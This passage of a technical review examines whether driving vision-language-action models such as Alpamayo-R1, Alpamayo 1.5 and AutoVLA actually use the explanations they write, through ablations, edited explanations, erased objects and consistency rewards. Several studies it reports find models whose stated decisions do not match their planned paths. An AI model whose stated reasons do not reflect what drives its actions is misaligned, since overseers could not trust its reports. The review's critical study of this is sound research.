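| Distance between events, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

The paper's abstract describes these results as a 35 per cent reduction in the off-road rate and a 25 per cent reduction in close encounters. The car left the road in about 13 of the 75 scenarios without explanations and about 8 with them. Close encounters occurred in about three scenarios without explanations and two with them, and a difference of about one scenario is very weak evidence that explanations reduce close encounters.

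The off-road result is stronger but still uncertain. If the ranges in the table are standard errors, the difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the models were equally good. The two models score the same on the measure that leaves out close encounters caused by others.

The simulation has two other limitations. The other vehicles and pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a driver behind will not brake if the car stops unexpectedly. NVIDIA also excludes events that happen when the car is more than 4 metres from its original path, because rendered images become less reliable far from that path. This means some of the worst departures don't count against either model.

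### Equal scores without text or images

Song and colleagues studied which inputs their models depend on. They built a dataset called DriveMind from nuPlan, a collection of real drives with detailed annotations, and used about 50,000 examples to train Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose VLM with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives the car-state inputs as text: the car's current speed, its positions and speeds over the past three seconds, and a point on the route ahead. The model writes an explanation, then writes out the car's position and velocity every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds, also as text.

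GPT-4.1 wrote the training explanations from the correct positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver went on to take. It was instructed to write as if it were predicting that path. Reviewers checked about 5,000 examples and sent back only two. As in NVIDIA's dataset, the explanations fit the driver's decision because they were written after that decision was known.

The team then trained versions of the model without some of these elements. They tested each version on 2,800 scenarios, 200 of each of 14 types. The figures below are for a three-second horizon.

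| Version of the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, car-state inputs and explanation | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| Images and car-state inputs, no explanation | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| Car-state inputs only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Images and explanation, without past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
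| Images and explanation, without past motion or current speed | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m | 5.27% |
| Images and explanation, without any car-state inputs | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

Removing the explanations made no difference to the closed-loop score, and neither did removing the images as well. Removing the car-state inputs lowered it by 13 points. The version with explanations had the lowest collision ratio, but if the ratio is a share of the 2,800 scenarios, this means about 60 collisions against 71, a difference that could easily be chance. LLaVA-1.6, another general-purpose VLM, gave a similar result, scoring 91.32 with images and explanations and 92.87 with car-state inputs alone.

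A model without images can score well in closed loop because it keeps receiving the car's updated speed and position, so it can continue a turn or stop already under way. In scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the version without images scored 95.06, against 95.27 for the full model. The version without images has no information about the pedestrian, but a car that is already waiting will usually still be waiting a moment later.

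The scoring formula is lenient towards such a model. The closed-loop score is

100 · *G* · (5*D* + 5*T* + 4*S* + 5*P* + 2*C*) / 21,

where *D* measures driving in the right direction, *T* the time left before a possible collision, *S* respect for the speed limit, *P* progress along the route and *C* comfort. Each lies between 0 and 1. The factor *G* is zero if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the drivable area or makes hardly any progress. No term covers traffic lights, so running a red light costs points only if the car hits or nearly hits something, or breaks some other rule. A model that reads the lights correctly gets little credit for it.

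The open-loop score is even coarser. A scenario can get full marks with an average ADE of nearly 8 metres, as long as no more than 30 per cent of the plans go badly wrong at some point. An improvement of a few centimetres, like the one NVIDIA reports, would not change the score.

Song and colleagues did not train a version that used images but neither car-state inputs nor text. They removed the car-state inputs only from versions that write explanations or, for another model called OmniDrive, learn from a series of separate questions about the scene. The score of 79.19 therefore shows how much the model depends on the car-state inputs, but not whether the explanations helped once those inputs were removed. A version without either might also have scored about 79, or much less.

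### Testing what moves the path

Song and colleagues also tested what the trained model uses when it plans. In one test, they let the model write its explanation, replaced the driving decision at the end with an incompatible one from another scenario, and then had it generate the path. The closed-loop score fell from 92.38 to 92.17. Replacing the images with ones of a contradictory scene lowered the score to 92.27. Cropping the images and adding noise lowered it slightly more, to 90.79, perhaps because distorted images disrupt the network in a way that normal images of the wrong scene do not.

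If the model had followed the replacement decisions, its scores should have fallen much further. But the rest of the explanation, including the description of the lanes and nearby vehicles, was unchanged. The team also reports only the scores, not how far each path moved, so the new decisions may have shifted some paths by a metre or so without causing an offence.

The team then measured the attention weights of a version of the model that had received further training with rewards for accurate paths. While it generated the path, its attention was distributed as follows.

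| Source | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
| Car-state inputs | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| Its own explanation | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |

Most of the remaining attention went to other text. Song and colleagues stress that the share for the car-state inputs grew and that the share for the images was tiny. But the explanation received more attention than the car-state inputs in the early and middle layers, and nearly a fifth of the total in the final layer. The explanation is also much longer, so it could receive more attention simply because it has more tokens. As with Alpamayo-R1, attention to a word does not show that the word affected the path. These figures are better evidence that the model makes little use of images than that it does not use its explanations.

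In a more direct test, the researchers added a small false sideways velocity to the car-state inputs, equal to a fraction *δ* of the car's speed *v*. A car moving sideways at that rate would be *δ* · *v* · *T* metres off its path after *T* seconds. The researchers divided the shift in the planned path's endpoint by this distance. A result of 0 means that the false velocity had no effect on the endpoint, and 1 means that the endpoint moved by the full distance.

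If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and *δ* is 0.1, the false velocity is 1 metre per second, which would carry the car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. The average ratio at this setting was 2.17 across 300 scenarios, so the end of the path would typically move about 6.5 metres, enough to put the car in another lane. The false velocity contradicts the images, which show the car driving straight ahead. GPT-4o, which was not trained on DriveMind, had an average ratio of 1.35.

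In another version of the test, the team mirrored the car's past sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and the planned manoeuvre reversed too. In every case they inspected, the model still wrote a correct explanation for a manoeuvre in one direction, then planned a path in the other. This shows more clearly than the scores that the model's explanation and path can come from different inputs.

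Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that the explanation is a by-product of training and does not causally affect planning. To test whether better explanations would change the planning, they rewarded the model for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered in each scene. It learned to mention more than 70 per cent of them, but the false velocity still moved its path by 5.77 metres on average, compared with 5.89 before. They also trained a version to explain first and then plan from its own explanations. It scored 91.45 in closed loop with the car-state inputs and 74.62 without them.

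There is very good evidence that these models depend heavily on car-state inputs. The evidence that the text has no effect at all is weaker, because it rests mainly on replaced decisions and a coarse score. Song and colleagues go further and call the disconnect fundamental to current ways of training such models. Their tests are too narrow to support that claim, since they covered three models in detail and GPT-4o more briefly, all with the car-state inputs written out in the prompt.

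### Why the two studies disagree

The planning horizon probably accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a driver is about to brake at a constant rate *a*, and nothing in the car's past motion reveals it. A model that assumes constant speed will misplace the car by

½ · *a* · *t*²

after *t* seconds. At 2 metres per second squared, the error is 9 metres after three seconds and 36 metres after six. Knowing the driver's decision is therefore worth about four times as much over the longer period.

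NVIDIA's figures follow this pattern. When the small model was given a route, explanations reduced its error by 4 centimetres over six seconds but by less than 1 centimetre over three. On hard cases, they reduced it by 12.6 centimetres over six seconds and 2.5 over three. The two studies' results differ little over three seconds. Song and colleagues planned only that far ahead and give ADE to the nearest centimetre, so a gain of 8 millimetres would barely have shown in their results.

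The share of hard cases explains less than one might expect. Half of the 14 scenario types in the DriveMind test count as hard, including turns and lane changes, and on those the version without images scored 88.84 against 88.56 for the full model. But even in a hard scenario, the car's motion can be enough to predict what it will do, for example when it is halfway through a turn. NVIDIA's annotators instead marked the moment just before the driver began to brake or steer. At that moment, past motion is least useful for predicting what comes next, and a model has more to gain from working out the decision.

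The amount of training data may matter too. DriveMind has about 50,000 examples. Alpamayo-R1 learned explanations from 700,000 clips, after earlier training on 80,000 hours of driving. In a separate NVIDIA experiment that varied the amount of data, a path-planning model trained on 100,000 clips began to memorise its examples. A model with few examples might rely on the easy relationship between past and future motion before it learns to use images or explanations. But Song and colleagues started from a model that already had general training on images and text, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

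Larger models did not consistently gain more from explanations. The models with 7 billion parameters gained nothing, while NVIDIA reported gains with half a billion. Within NVIDIA's experiments, the larger model gained more, but NVIDIA compared only two sizes and trained each once. Song and colleagues did not fine-tune anything much larger than 7 billion parameters.

Both teams used simulations in which other traffic doesn't react to the car, so this limitation cannot explain why their results disagree. It may, however, hide benefits that explanations would have in real traffic. For example, if a model writes that it will edge forward to signal a merge, the simulated driver won't make room. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* has since introduced simulated traffic that responds to the car, which would allow a better test.

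The results most plausibly mean that explanations help somewhat when a model has to anticipate a decision several seconds ahead, and hardly at all when it can extend the car's current motion. SimLingo is closer to the second case, since a version without language scored slightly higher than the full model. Song and colleagues accept Alpamayo-R1's improvements but fairly object that NVIDIA measured the quality of the paths without testing what caused them. In later experiments, researchers addressed this objection by editing the explanations of the released Alpamayo models.

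### A small camera-only model

In November 2026, a much smaller model that writes no text beat Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. The research organisation KE:SAI described the model in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) and released it with its training data and code in a package called py123d_garage. The model has 68 million parameters, about 1/150 as many as Alpamayo 1.5. It takes the current front-camera image, one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three points on the route ahead. Training took less than a day on eight graphics processors.

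The model's designers worried about the same shortcut that Song and colleagues found, which driving researchers call the copycat problem. A network learns that the car's speed usually stays the same, so it brakes too late when the vehicle ahead slows down. Route points cause a similar problem, because steering towards them is easier than interpreting the road, so the network does it even when a point is off the road.

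KE:SAI addresses this by withholding the car's speed and the route points at first. The network first learns to locate the road and other objects in the images. It then learns to plan paths using the car's speed but not the route points. In the last stage it also receives the three route points, but training drops each one with a probability of 91 per cent. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75 per cent, of the examples, so the network still has to rely on its camera images. KE:SAI found that introducing the route points late worked better than providing them from the start, with the same amount of computation.

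This result shows that a model can outscore Alpamayo in AlpaSim without explanation text or a large language model, but it does not show that writing text makes a model drive worse, because the two models differ in nearly everything else. The small model trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. About 7 of those hours came from AlpaSim's own training scenes and may have prepared it for the simulator's artificial images. Alpamayo 1 trained on 80,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings. The models also differ in their cameras, their route information and how they learned to perceive the road. To isolate the effect of text, KE:SAI would have to add explanations to its own model, or remove them from Alpamayo, and repeat the test.

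KE:SAI also developed the winning model and helps NVIDIA run the AlpaSim challenge, so it knows the simulator unusually well. But it has published its code and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failed ones. This makes its work much easier for outsiders to check than NVIDIA's training, because NVIDIA has not released the full data or the complete training recipe.

### Which models lead the benchmarks

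Models that write no text have also led several public benchmarks. *LEAD* (2025) reports a score of 95 for a planner without language on Bench2Drive, a set of short simulated routes. SteerVLA scored 90.71 on the same benchmark with detailed written instructions. The LEAD planner learns by imitating a simulated expert that has information the planner cannot observe, such as the position of a car hidden behind a truck, and its training reduces this mismatch.

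*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports the best results as of September 2026 on HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop driving benchmark. Its system plans from camera images and produces no text. It learned from a teacher model that trained in simulations based on real drives and had information that a camera-only model lacks. The teacher can show how to drive to several destinations from the same scene, while a recording of a human driver shows only one. On nuPlan, the teacher averaged 93.57 and scored higher than a replay of the human drivers' paths, which leaves little room for explanations or anything else to raise scores on that benchmark. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues) reports similar benchmark results for planners that learned entirely by driving among simulated vehicles.

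According to *Alpamayo-R1*, Poutine, a model that reasons in text, won Waymo's 2025 challenge for driving from camera images. The challenge concentrates on rare situations, where a VLM's general knowledge should be most useful, but it is an open-loop test. By October 2025, *RAP* (2025) reported that a planner without language ranked first on the same benchmark and three others, including Bench2Drive. That planner is also trained on simple computer-drawn versions of recorded scenes.

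DriveZero produces no written explanations, but language may still have contributed to its knowledge of what things look like. Its perception network learned from four existing vision models, one of which, SigLIP2, was trained on images with captions.

Benchmark rules can also favour models that write less. The AlpaSim challenge allows 16 GiB of graphics memory and sets a target of one plan every 0.1 seconds, according to KE:SAI. These limits are reasonable for a car, but Alpamayo 1.5 needs roughly 20 GiB for its parameters alone if each takes up two bytes, and in *FlashDrive*'s tests, writing the explanation alone took longer than 0.1 seconds before optimisation. *SIMFORGE-D1.5* describes a version that is 35 per cent smaller and fits within 14.42 GiB, so such models can meet the memory limit, but their developers have to put effort into shrinking them that others can put into improving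 the driving.

The challenge will compare more models under common rules than either NVIDIA or Song and colleagues did, and its larger track will use private scenes from nine countries. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the organisers will present the results at the NeurIPS 2026 conference. However, the ranking will be a poor guide to the value of explanations, because entrants choose their own models and training methods. They could also start from KE:SAI's text-free model. After complaints that this model was released late, the organisers extended one deadline by about two weeks to give teams time to build on it.

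## Changing the explanation or the scene in a trained model

Researchers test whether a trained model uses the explanation it writes by editing the explanation and checking whether the planned path changes. In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues did this with the released models AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They measured how far the path moved, which Song and colleagues had not reported for their similar test.

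### Editing the sentence before the model plans

The test starts with an ordinary run, in which the model writes an explanation and plans a path. The researchers then feed the same explanation back in, as if the model had just written it, and have the model plan again with the same random seed. The resulting path is the reference. Next they feed in an edited explanation, keep everything else the same, and compute the ADE between the new path and the reference.

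| Edit | What the model receives in place of its own words |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Filler | Dots and line breaks, with as many tokens as the original |
| Graft | The decision sentence from another scene |
| Rewrite | A new decision in the same style, so that a nudge left around a truck on the right becomes a nudge right around a truck on the left |
| Denial | A fixed template, so that stopping for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the way is clear and the car should keep its speed |

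Llama, a language model, did the rewriting. Another language model, Qwen, sorted every decision by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed, accelerate) and direction (left, straight on, right), so the team could check that the new decision differed from the old one.

A network may react to any change in its input, even a harmless one. Llama therefore also paraphrased each explanation without changing its meaning, and the team subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For an edit *T* in a scene *s*,

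Δ*_T*(*s*) = ADE(path after edit *T*, reference) − ADE(path after paraphrase, reference).

If a rewrite that changes the meaning moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect attributed to the new meaning is the difference, 0.6 metres. The difference is negative when the paraphrase moves the path further than the rewrite does.

Some models' paths also shift more easily than others', whatever the change. To account for this, the researchers blanked each model's cameras and measured how far its path moved. Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 3.28 metres. Rewriting the decision moved the path by 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did, or about 19 per cent of the camera effect.

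### Four models, two patterns

The team used 799 scenes from nuScenes and 349 events from NVIDIA's own recordings, with three random seeds for each. The percentages below are shares of the camera-blanking effect.

| Model and recordings | Deletion | Filler | Graft | Rewrite | Denial | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
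| ORION, nuScenes | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to whether an explanation was present than to its content. Deleting the explanation or replacing it with filler had an average effect of about 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for the three edits that changed the decision. An empty explanation slot is an unusual input, which alone may disturb the path, so the larger effect does not show that the two models need the information in the text.

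The comparison is also a little unfair to AutoVLA and ORION. An Alpamayo explanation is a single sentence, and the edits replaced all of it. AutoVLA and ORION produce much more text, and the team changed only AutoVLA's rationale for its action and the justification that follows ORION's recommended action. The remaining text could still indicate the original decision. Even so, AutoVLA's path moved by 8 to 10 per cent after a rewrite, so the content of its rationale has some effect.

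Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of decision, by 14 to 19 per cent. Yet deleting its explanation moved the path only 5 millimetres more than paraphrasing it did. A false explanation can change the model's path, but in most scenes the model plans nearly the same path with its own explanation as with none, apparently because the images and past motion already contain the information the explanation would add.

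Alpamayo-R1's results are harder to interpret. A rewrite had five times the effect of a denial, although both contradict the original decision. A rewrite resembles the model's training sentences and starts with the new manoeuvre, while the denial in the published example starts with a remark about the road ahead. The model may respond more to a familiar opening such as "nudge right" than to the meaning of the whole sentence.

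These weights also lack the final reinforcement learning stage described in NVIDIA's paper, so the result cannot refute the paper's claims about that stage. Alpamayo 1.5 did have reinforcement learning, and its path depends more consistently on the content of the text. The extra training could explain this difference, but so could Alpamayo 1.5's newer backbone or its training on more explanations. Manalu and colleagues nonetheless treat the pair as a comparison of training methods.

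Whether 0.64 metres is a lot depends on the decision. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the new sentence says to stop, braking at 2 metres per second squared instead of holding its speed will change its path over 6.4 seconds by about 14 metres on average. If the new sentence says to pass an obstacle half a metre to the right instead of half a metre to the left, the paths will differ by a metre at most. The published averages combine changes of speed and direction. An average of 0.64 metres could therefore mean that every path moved a little or, much more alarmingly for safety, that the car followed a false instruction to stop in about one scene in 20 and kept to its original path in the rest.

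### Whether a planner should obey a false sentence

A small effect from changing the explanation is not necessarily a defect. If a pedestrian is on the crosswalk and someone changes the explanation to say that the way is clear, a safe car should still brake. A planner should give more weight to its cameras than to a sentence that contradicts them, because one that followed every edit would be dangerous.

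The objection is a defense of the driving, but accepting it means dropping part of what developers claim about the explanation. If the model would have planned the same path after the opposite explanation, the explanation did not determine the path. It could still be accurate commentary if the image of the pedestrian caused both the explanation and the braking.

A planner that sensibly overrides false text should follow the text more when the scene leaves the choice open, such as when the car could either wait behind a stopped van or pass it. It should also respond more to a false warning than to a false all-clear, since braking unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than failing to brake. Manalu and colleagues did not separate their scenes in these ways.

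*CausalDriveBench* includes a small experiment that comes closer. The researchers took one scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light and replaced the explanation with five others. One warned of a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, one said the light had turned red and called for emergency braking, and the other three called for hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. When the camera images were available, the replacements had no visible effect on the paths of Alpamayo 1.5 or OpenREAD, another driving VLA. When the researchers masked the images, OpenREAD's five paths diverged, and they diverged further when the past motion was masked too. This is consistent with a planner that relies mainly on its cameras and uses the text when it lacks better information.

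Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed close together even when the text was the only input left. The objection cannot explain this, because there were no images to contradict the words. But the result comes from a single scene at a green light, and running the model without images or past motion is far outside its training. The result also seems inconsistent with the 14 to 19 per cent that Manalu and colleagues measured, although a moderate average over 349 events could still include scenes with no effect. *CausalDriveBench* calls the explanation "functionally decorative", which is a stronger claim than one scene can support.

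A fairer test would mislead the model in some other way and then give it a true explanation. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) did this with robot arms. Changing the object named in the instruction cut a robot's success rate to 11.5 per cent. Inserting the correct reasoning, with the wrong instruction still in place, raised it to 59.3 per cent. The robot's text clearly influenced its actions and could improve them.

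Another robot model, DeepThinkVLA, gave the opposite result. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), it succeeded 89 per cent of the time with corrected reasoning, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no reasoning at all. Removing the text changed 18.6 per cent of the actions compared, so the text had an effect, but correcting it did not reliably move the actions the intended way. The same could be true of a driving model whose path shifts after an edit. ADE measures how far the path moved but not in which direction, so Alpamayo 1.5's path moved at most 0.64 metres, on average, towards what the new sentence said, beyond the effect of a paraphrase.

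### Text, cameras and past motion

The effect of blanking the cameras is a convenient baseline for comparison, but it may be a small one. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, removed one input at a time from Alpamayo 1.5 in 120 recorded clips and measured the shift along the road separately from the shift sideways. Along the road, removing the car's past motion moved the path about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the explanation moved it least. The cameras mattered much more for steering. In a repeat test on 120 unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, removing past motion still had about 12 times the effect of blanking the cameras.

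The camera effect on braking is already small, and a fifth of it is smaller still. The tenfold ratio probably exaggerates the imbalance, though, because a model without past motion has to estimate the car's speed from 0.4 seconds of video. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 89 metres in 6.4 seconds, so even an excellent planner would misplace it by many metres without its speed. The ratio shows that Alpamayo 1.5 needs the car's speed, as any planner would, but only suggests that it makes too little use of the camera images.

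### When the decision is itself a word

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Li Auto found that false text had a very large effect. They trained a model to name the direction to take and to plan a path to a target, reasoning in writing before each task. They then either replaced its reasoning with a fixed text that didn't fit the scene or kept its own text and inverted the direction words.

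| Reasoning supplied | Score for naming the direction (F1, out of 100) | Error of the planned path (ADE) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14 | 1.83 m |
| Text that does not fit the scene | 11.84 | 2.00 m |
| Its own, with directions inverted | 16.80 | 1.88 m |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning actively controls the decision. It clearly controls the named direction, but a language model that has just written "left" in its reasoning can easily repeat the word in its answer. The path error rose by only 9 per cent with the wrong text and 3 per cent with the inverted directions. This error measures distance from the human driver's path, so it may understate the change. If a path moves from 1.8 metres left of the driver's to 1.8 metres right of it, its ADE stays the same. Still, the path results show nothing like the collapse in the other column. A test that checks only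 whether a model's stated decision follows from its stated reasons would miss this difference between the named direction and the path.

The team also had the model decide first and explain afterwards, so the explanation could not influence the decision. The direction score rose to 74.50, and the path error was 1.80 metres. A model trained without explanations scored 73.49, with a path error of 1.82 metres. The differences are small, but they suggest that explanations can improve a model during training even if it doesn't use them when it decides, a question NVIDIA's experiments left open. Better-written explanations before the decision did about as well, with a direction score of 73.85 and the lowest path error, 1.74 metres, so putting the text first is not necessarily harmful. These results are hard for outsiders to check because Li Auto's driving data are private.

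### Removing the object that the text names

Editing a model's explanation tests whether the words help produce the path, but testing whether the cause it names is real requires changing the scene. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each model's explanation gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every frame and camera in which it appeared. They left the past motion and any instructions unchanged. The model then wrote a new explanation and planned a new path.

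Erasing a truck from a scene can leave behind its shadow, its reflection or the red glow of its tail lights. The team had five people rate the results of three editing programs and chose one that also removes such traces, which averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 for the next best. People corrected the outlines of the objects by hand and discarded scenes in which the edit left visible evidence. The edited sets covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

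None of the new explanations for the edited scenes referred to the missing object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the text depends on the images and is not just a stock phrase for the manoeuvre. However, the planned path did not always change with the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path as before.

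The team inspected the pairs of paths by eye and does not say how many failed to match the new text, so it is unclear whether the example is typical. The team also did not erase irrelevant objects for comparison. If removing a parked car on the far side of the road moved the path just as much as removing the truck, the movement would be weak evidence that the truck mattered. *What Do They See?* (2026) removed every detected object in each scene, one at a time, so its images could supply this comparison. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) addresses another weakness, which is measuring only how far a plan moves. It erased pedestrians from real frames for six driving models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, and recorded whether each plan became more or less cautious.

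Cercola and colleagues tested a simpler case, an obstacle in the car's lane. They rendered each scene in the CARLA simulator with and without the obstacle, and gave Alpamayo 1.5 the same past motion both times. In 58.1 per cent of the model's sampled paths, the car would have driven into the space the obstacle occupied. Yet a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the images whether the obstacle was there, and the model often mentioned it in the text. Information about the obstacle was available but had too little effect on the braking.

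The same happened in closed loop. The team took reconstructions of real drives with another car ahead and made that car stop. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 metres per second and hit the stopped car in 13. It never hit the car in the matching runs where that car drove on.

To find out whether the action expert was simply unable to brake hard enough, the researchers added a term to the denoising steps described earlier:

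*Aₜ₊δ* = *Aₜ* + *δ* · (predicted direction) − *η* · ∇*E*

Here *E* grows as the planned path runs further past a safe stopping point, its gradient ∇*E* gives the change to the plan that would increase *E* fastest, and *η* sets the strength of the correction. The model's weights, images and explanation stayed the same. Given the stopped car's exact position, the corrected model avoided the car in all 24 scenes. So the action expert can produce the braking, but its ordinary inputs often fail to trigger it. The correction is meant for diagnosis, not for use on the road, because a real car has no exact list of obstacles.

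In another experiment with Alpamayo 1.5, the text and the planned path diverged more sharply. Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped car 8 metres ahead, either in line with the lane or turned sideways across it. Turning the car sideways raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but changed the length of the planned path by only 0.41 metres. However, most paths at that distance already ended nearly at a standstill, which left little room for more braking. A car is also longer than it is wide, so if the 8 metres were measured to its centre, turning it moved its near side more than a metre further away. The researchers treat the result only as supporting evidence, because turning the car changed the images as well as the text.

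Senna, whose language model sends the planner a one-word command, showed a similar gap between what it described and the command it chose. It chose to slow down or stop in 12 per cent of scenes, whether or not a stopped vehicle was in the way, although it often described the vehicle when there was one. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Feng and colleagues that found the reverse, with small changes to the images altering Alpamayo-R1's driving, and sometimes causing collisions, while its explanations stayed the same.

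### Going the way the text says

In their last test, Manalu and colleagues take the scenes in which a model writes that it will go left or right and check whether the planned path ends to the left or right of the line it started on. They don't change the explanation or the scene.

| Model and recordings | Path ends on the stated side | Median sideways gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
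| AutoVLA, nuScenes | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Both Alpamayo models performed at about chance level. Manalu and colleagues conclude that a stated direction gives almost no information about where these models' paths go. That is true of where the paths end, but the endpoint is a poor measure of a nudge. Suppose the car moves a metre to the left to get around a parked van and is back in the middle of its lane five seconds later. It followed the stated direction, but on a straight road its path ends with no sideways offset, so tiny errors decide whether it counts as a move to the left or right.

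Bends in the road add a larger error. Over a distance *x*, a bend with radius *R* carries the car about *x*² / (2*R*) sideways. A car at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, so even a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres shifts the endpoint by about 4.1 metres. A half-metre nudge to the left on a road that bends right would therefore count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's gap of 7 metres suggests that many of its statements were about turns at junctions, where the endpoint works well. The examples from Alpamayo 1.5 are nudges around trucks and barriers. The car's largest sideways distance from the centre of the lane would be a fairer test of those than its final position.

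AutoVLA's text and paths matched best on the direction test, but the evidence that the text produces the paths is weak. The researchers gave the model a driving instruction with each scene, and an instruction to turn left can lead to both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left. AutoVLA was also one of the two models whose paths changed least when the researchers altered the content of the text. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to edited text but did far worse on the direction test. A buyer who chose the model with the best match would therefore get one whose text affects its driving less than Alpamayo 1.5's does.

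### Tying the path to the words by rule

Engineers can force the path to depend on the text instead of relying on the network to learn to use it. Jain and colleagues started with a finished planner, Drive-JEPA, which proposes 32 paths and picks the one it rates highest. A separate VLM fills in a fact sheet with details such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and how far the road ahead is clear. A fixed program then removes any path that conflicts with the sheet, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light, and the planner picks the highest-rated path that remains. If no path is left, it keeps its original choice. The stated reason for each change is therefore its actual cause.

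On navhard, a benchmark of difficult scenes, the check raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. To test whether the content of the facts mattered, the team ran a control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The fact check beat this control by 2.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.1 to 4.2), so the benefit might have come merely from abandoning a bad first choice. When the check used exact facts from maps and annotations, it beat the corresponding control by 3.6 points, a margin clearly above zero.

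The same fact sheets did not help when the team fed them to learned components. One network, which re-ranked the planner's paths, changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the team removed the facts, so it was using them. But it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both versions did worse than the original planner, so a better network might still benefit from the facts. Similarly, DeepThinkVLA's actions depended on its text but did not improve when the text was corrected.

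The rule guarantees that the stated reason caused the change, but not that the reason is true. The check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the stated fact matched the simulator's data in only 40 per cent of them. In some frames the VLM reported a red light where there was none, and in a later version of the system such errors made the car stop short on a clear road. A reader of the log would see both why the car had stopped and that the reason was wrong.

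## Judging whether words and driving agree, and training for it

Engineers can use a fixed rule outside the network to make a path consistent with stated facts. NVIDIA instead trains the network to produce text and paths that agree. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and training adjusts the model according to each output's score. In 2026, other researchers proposed stricter scores, planners that must carry out a stated decision, and monitors that compare the text with the path while the car drives.

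### The rewards in Alpamayo-R1

For each training scene, the model generates a group of outputs, each with an explanation and a path. Every output *i* receives a reward *rᵢ*, and its advantage is the difference from the group's average *r̄*:

*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *r̄*

Training shifts probability towards the outputs with the highest advantages. A penalty keeps the model close to the version it started from.

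*Alpamayo-R1* describes three kinds of reward, one of which is for consistency between the explanation and the planned path. A program converts the path into simple actions on two axes, speed (such as braking) and steering (such as steering left), then searches the explanation for the stated decision. The reward is 1 if the two match on both axes, and 0 if they don't or if the program finds no decision from NVIDIA's closed list in the text. For example, "slow down for the cyclist and keep to the lane" earns 1 if the path brakes and stays in the lane, and 0 if it brakes but changes lanes.

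The second reward grades the explanation. A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, receives the latest camera images, the reference explanation from the Chain of Causation data and the new explanation. It gives a 5 if the behaviour and the causes fully match the reference, a 3 if the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 0 if the new explanation is unrelated or states the opposite. NVIDIA argues that such models check explanations of driving more reliably than they write them.

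The third reward concerns the path alone. It penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a model with half a billion parameters. The figures are for the path the model rated most likely out of six.

| Rewards | ADE | Explanation grade (0 to 5) | Consistency (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
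| Explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
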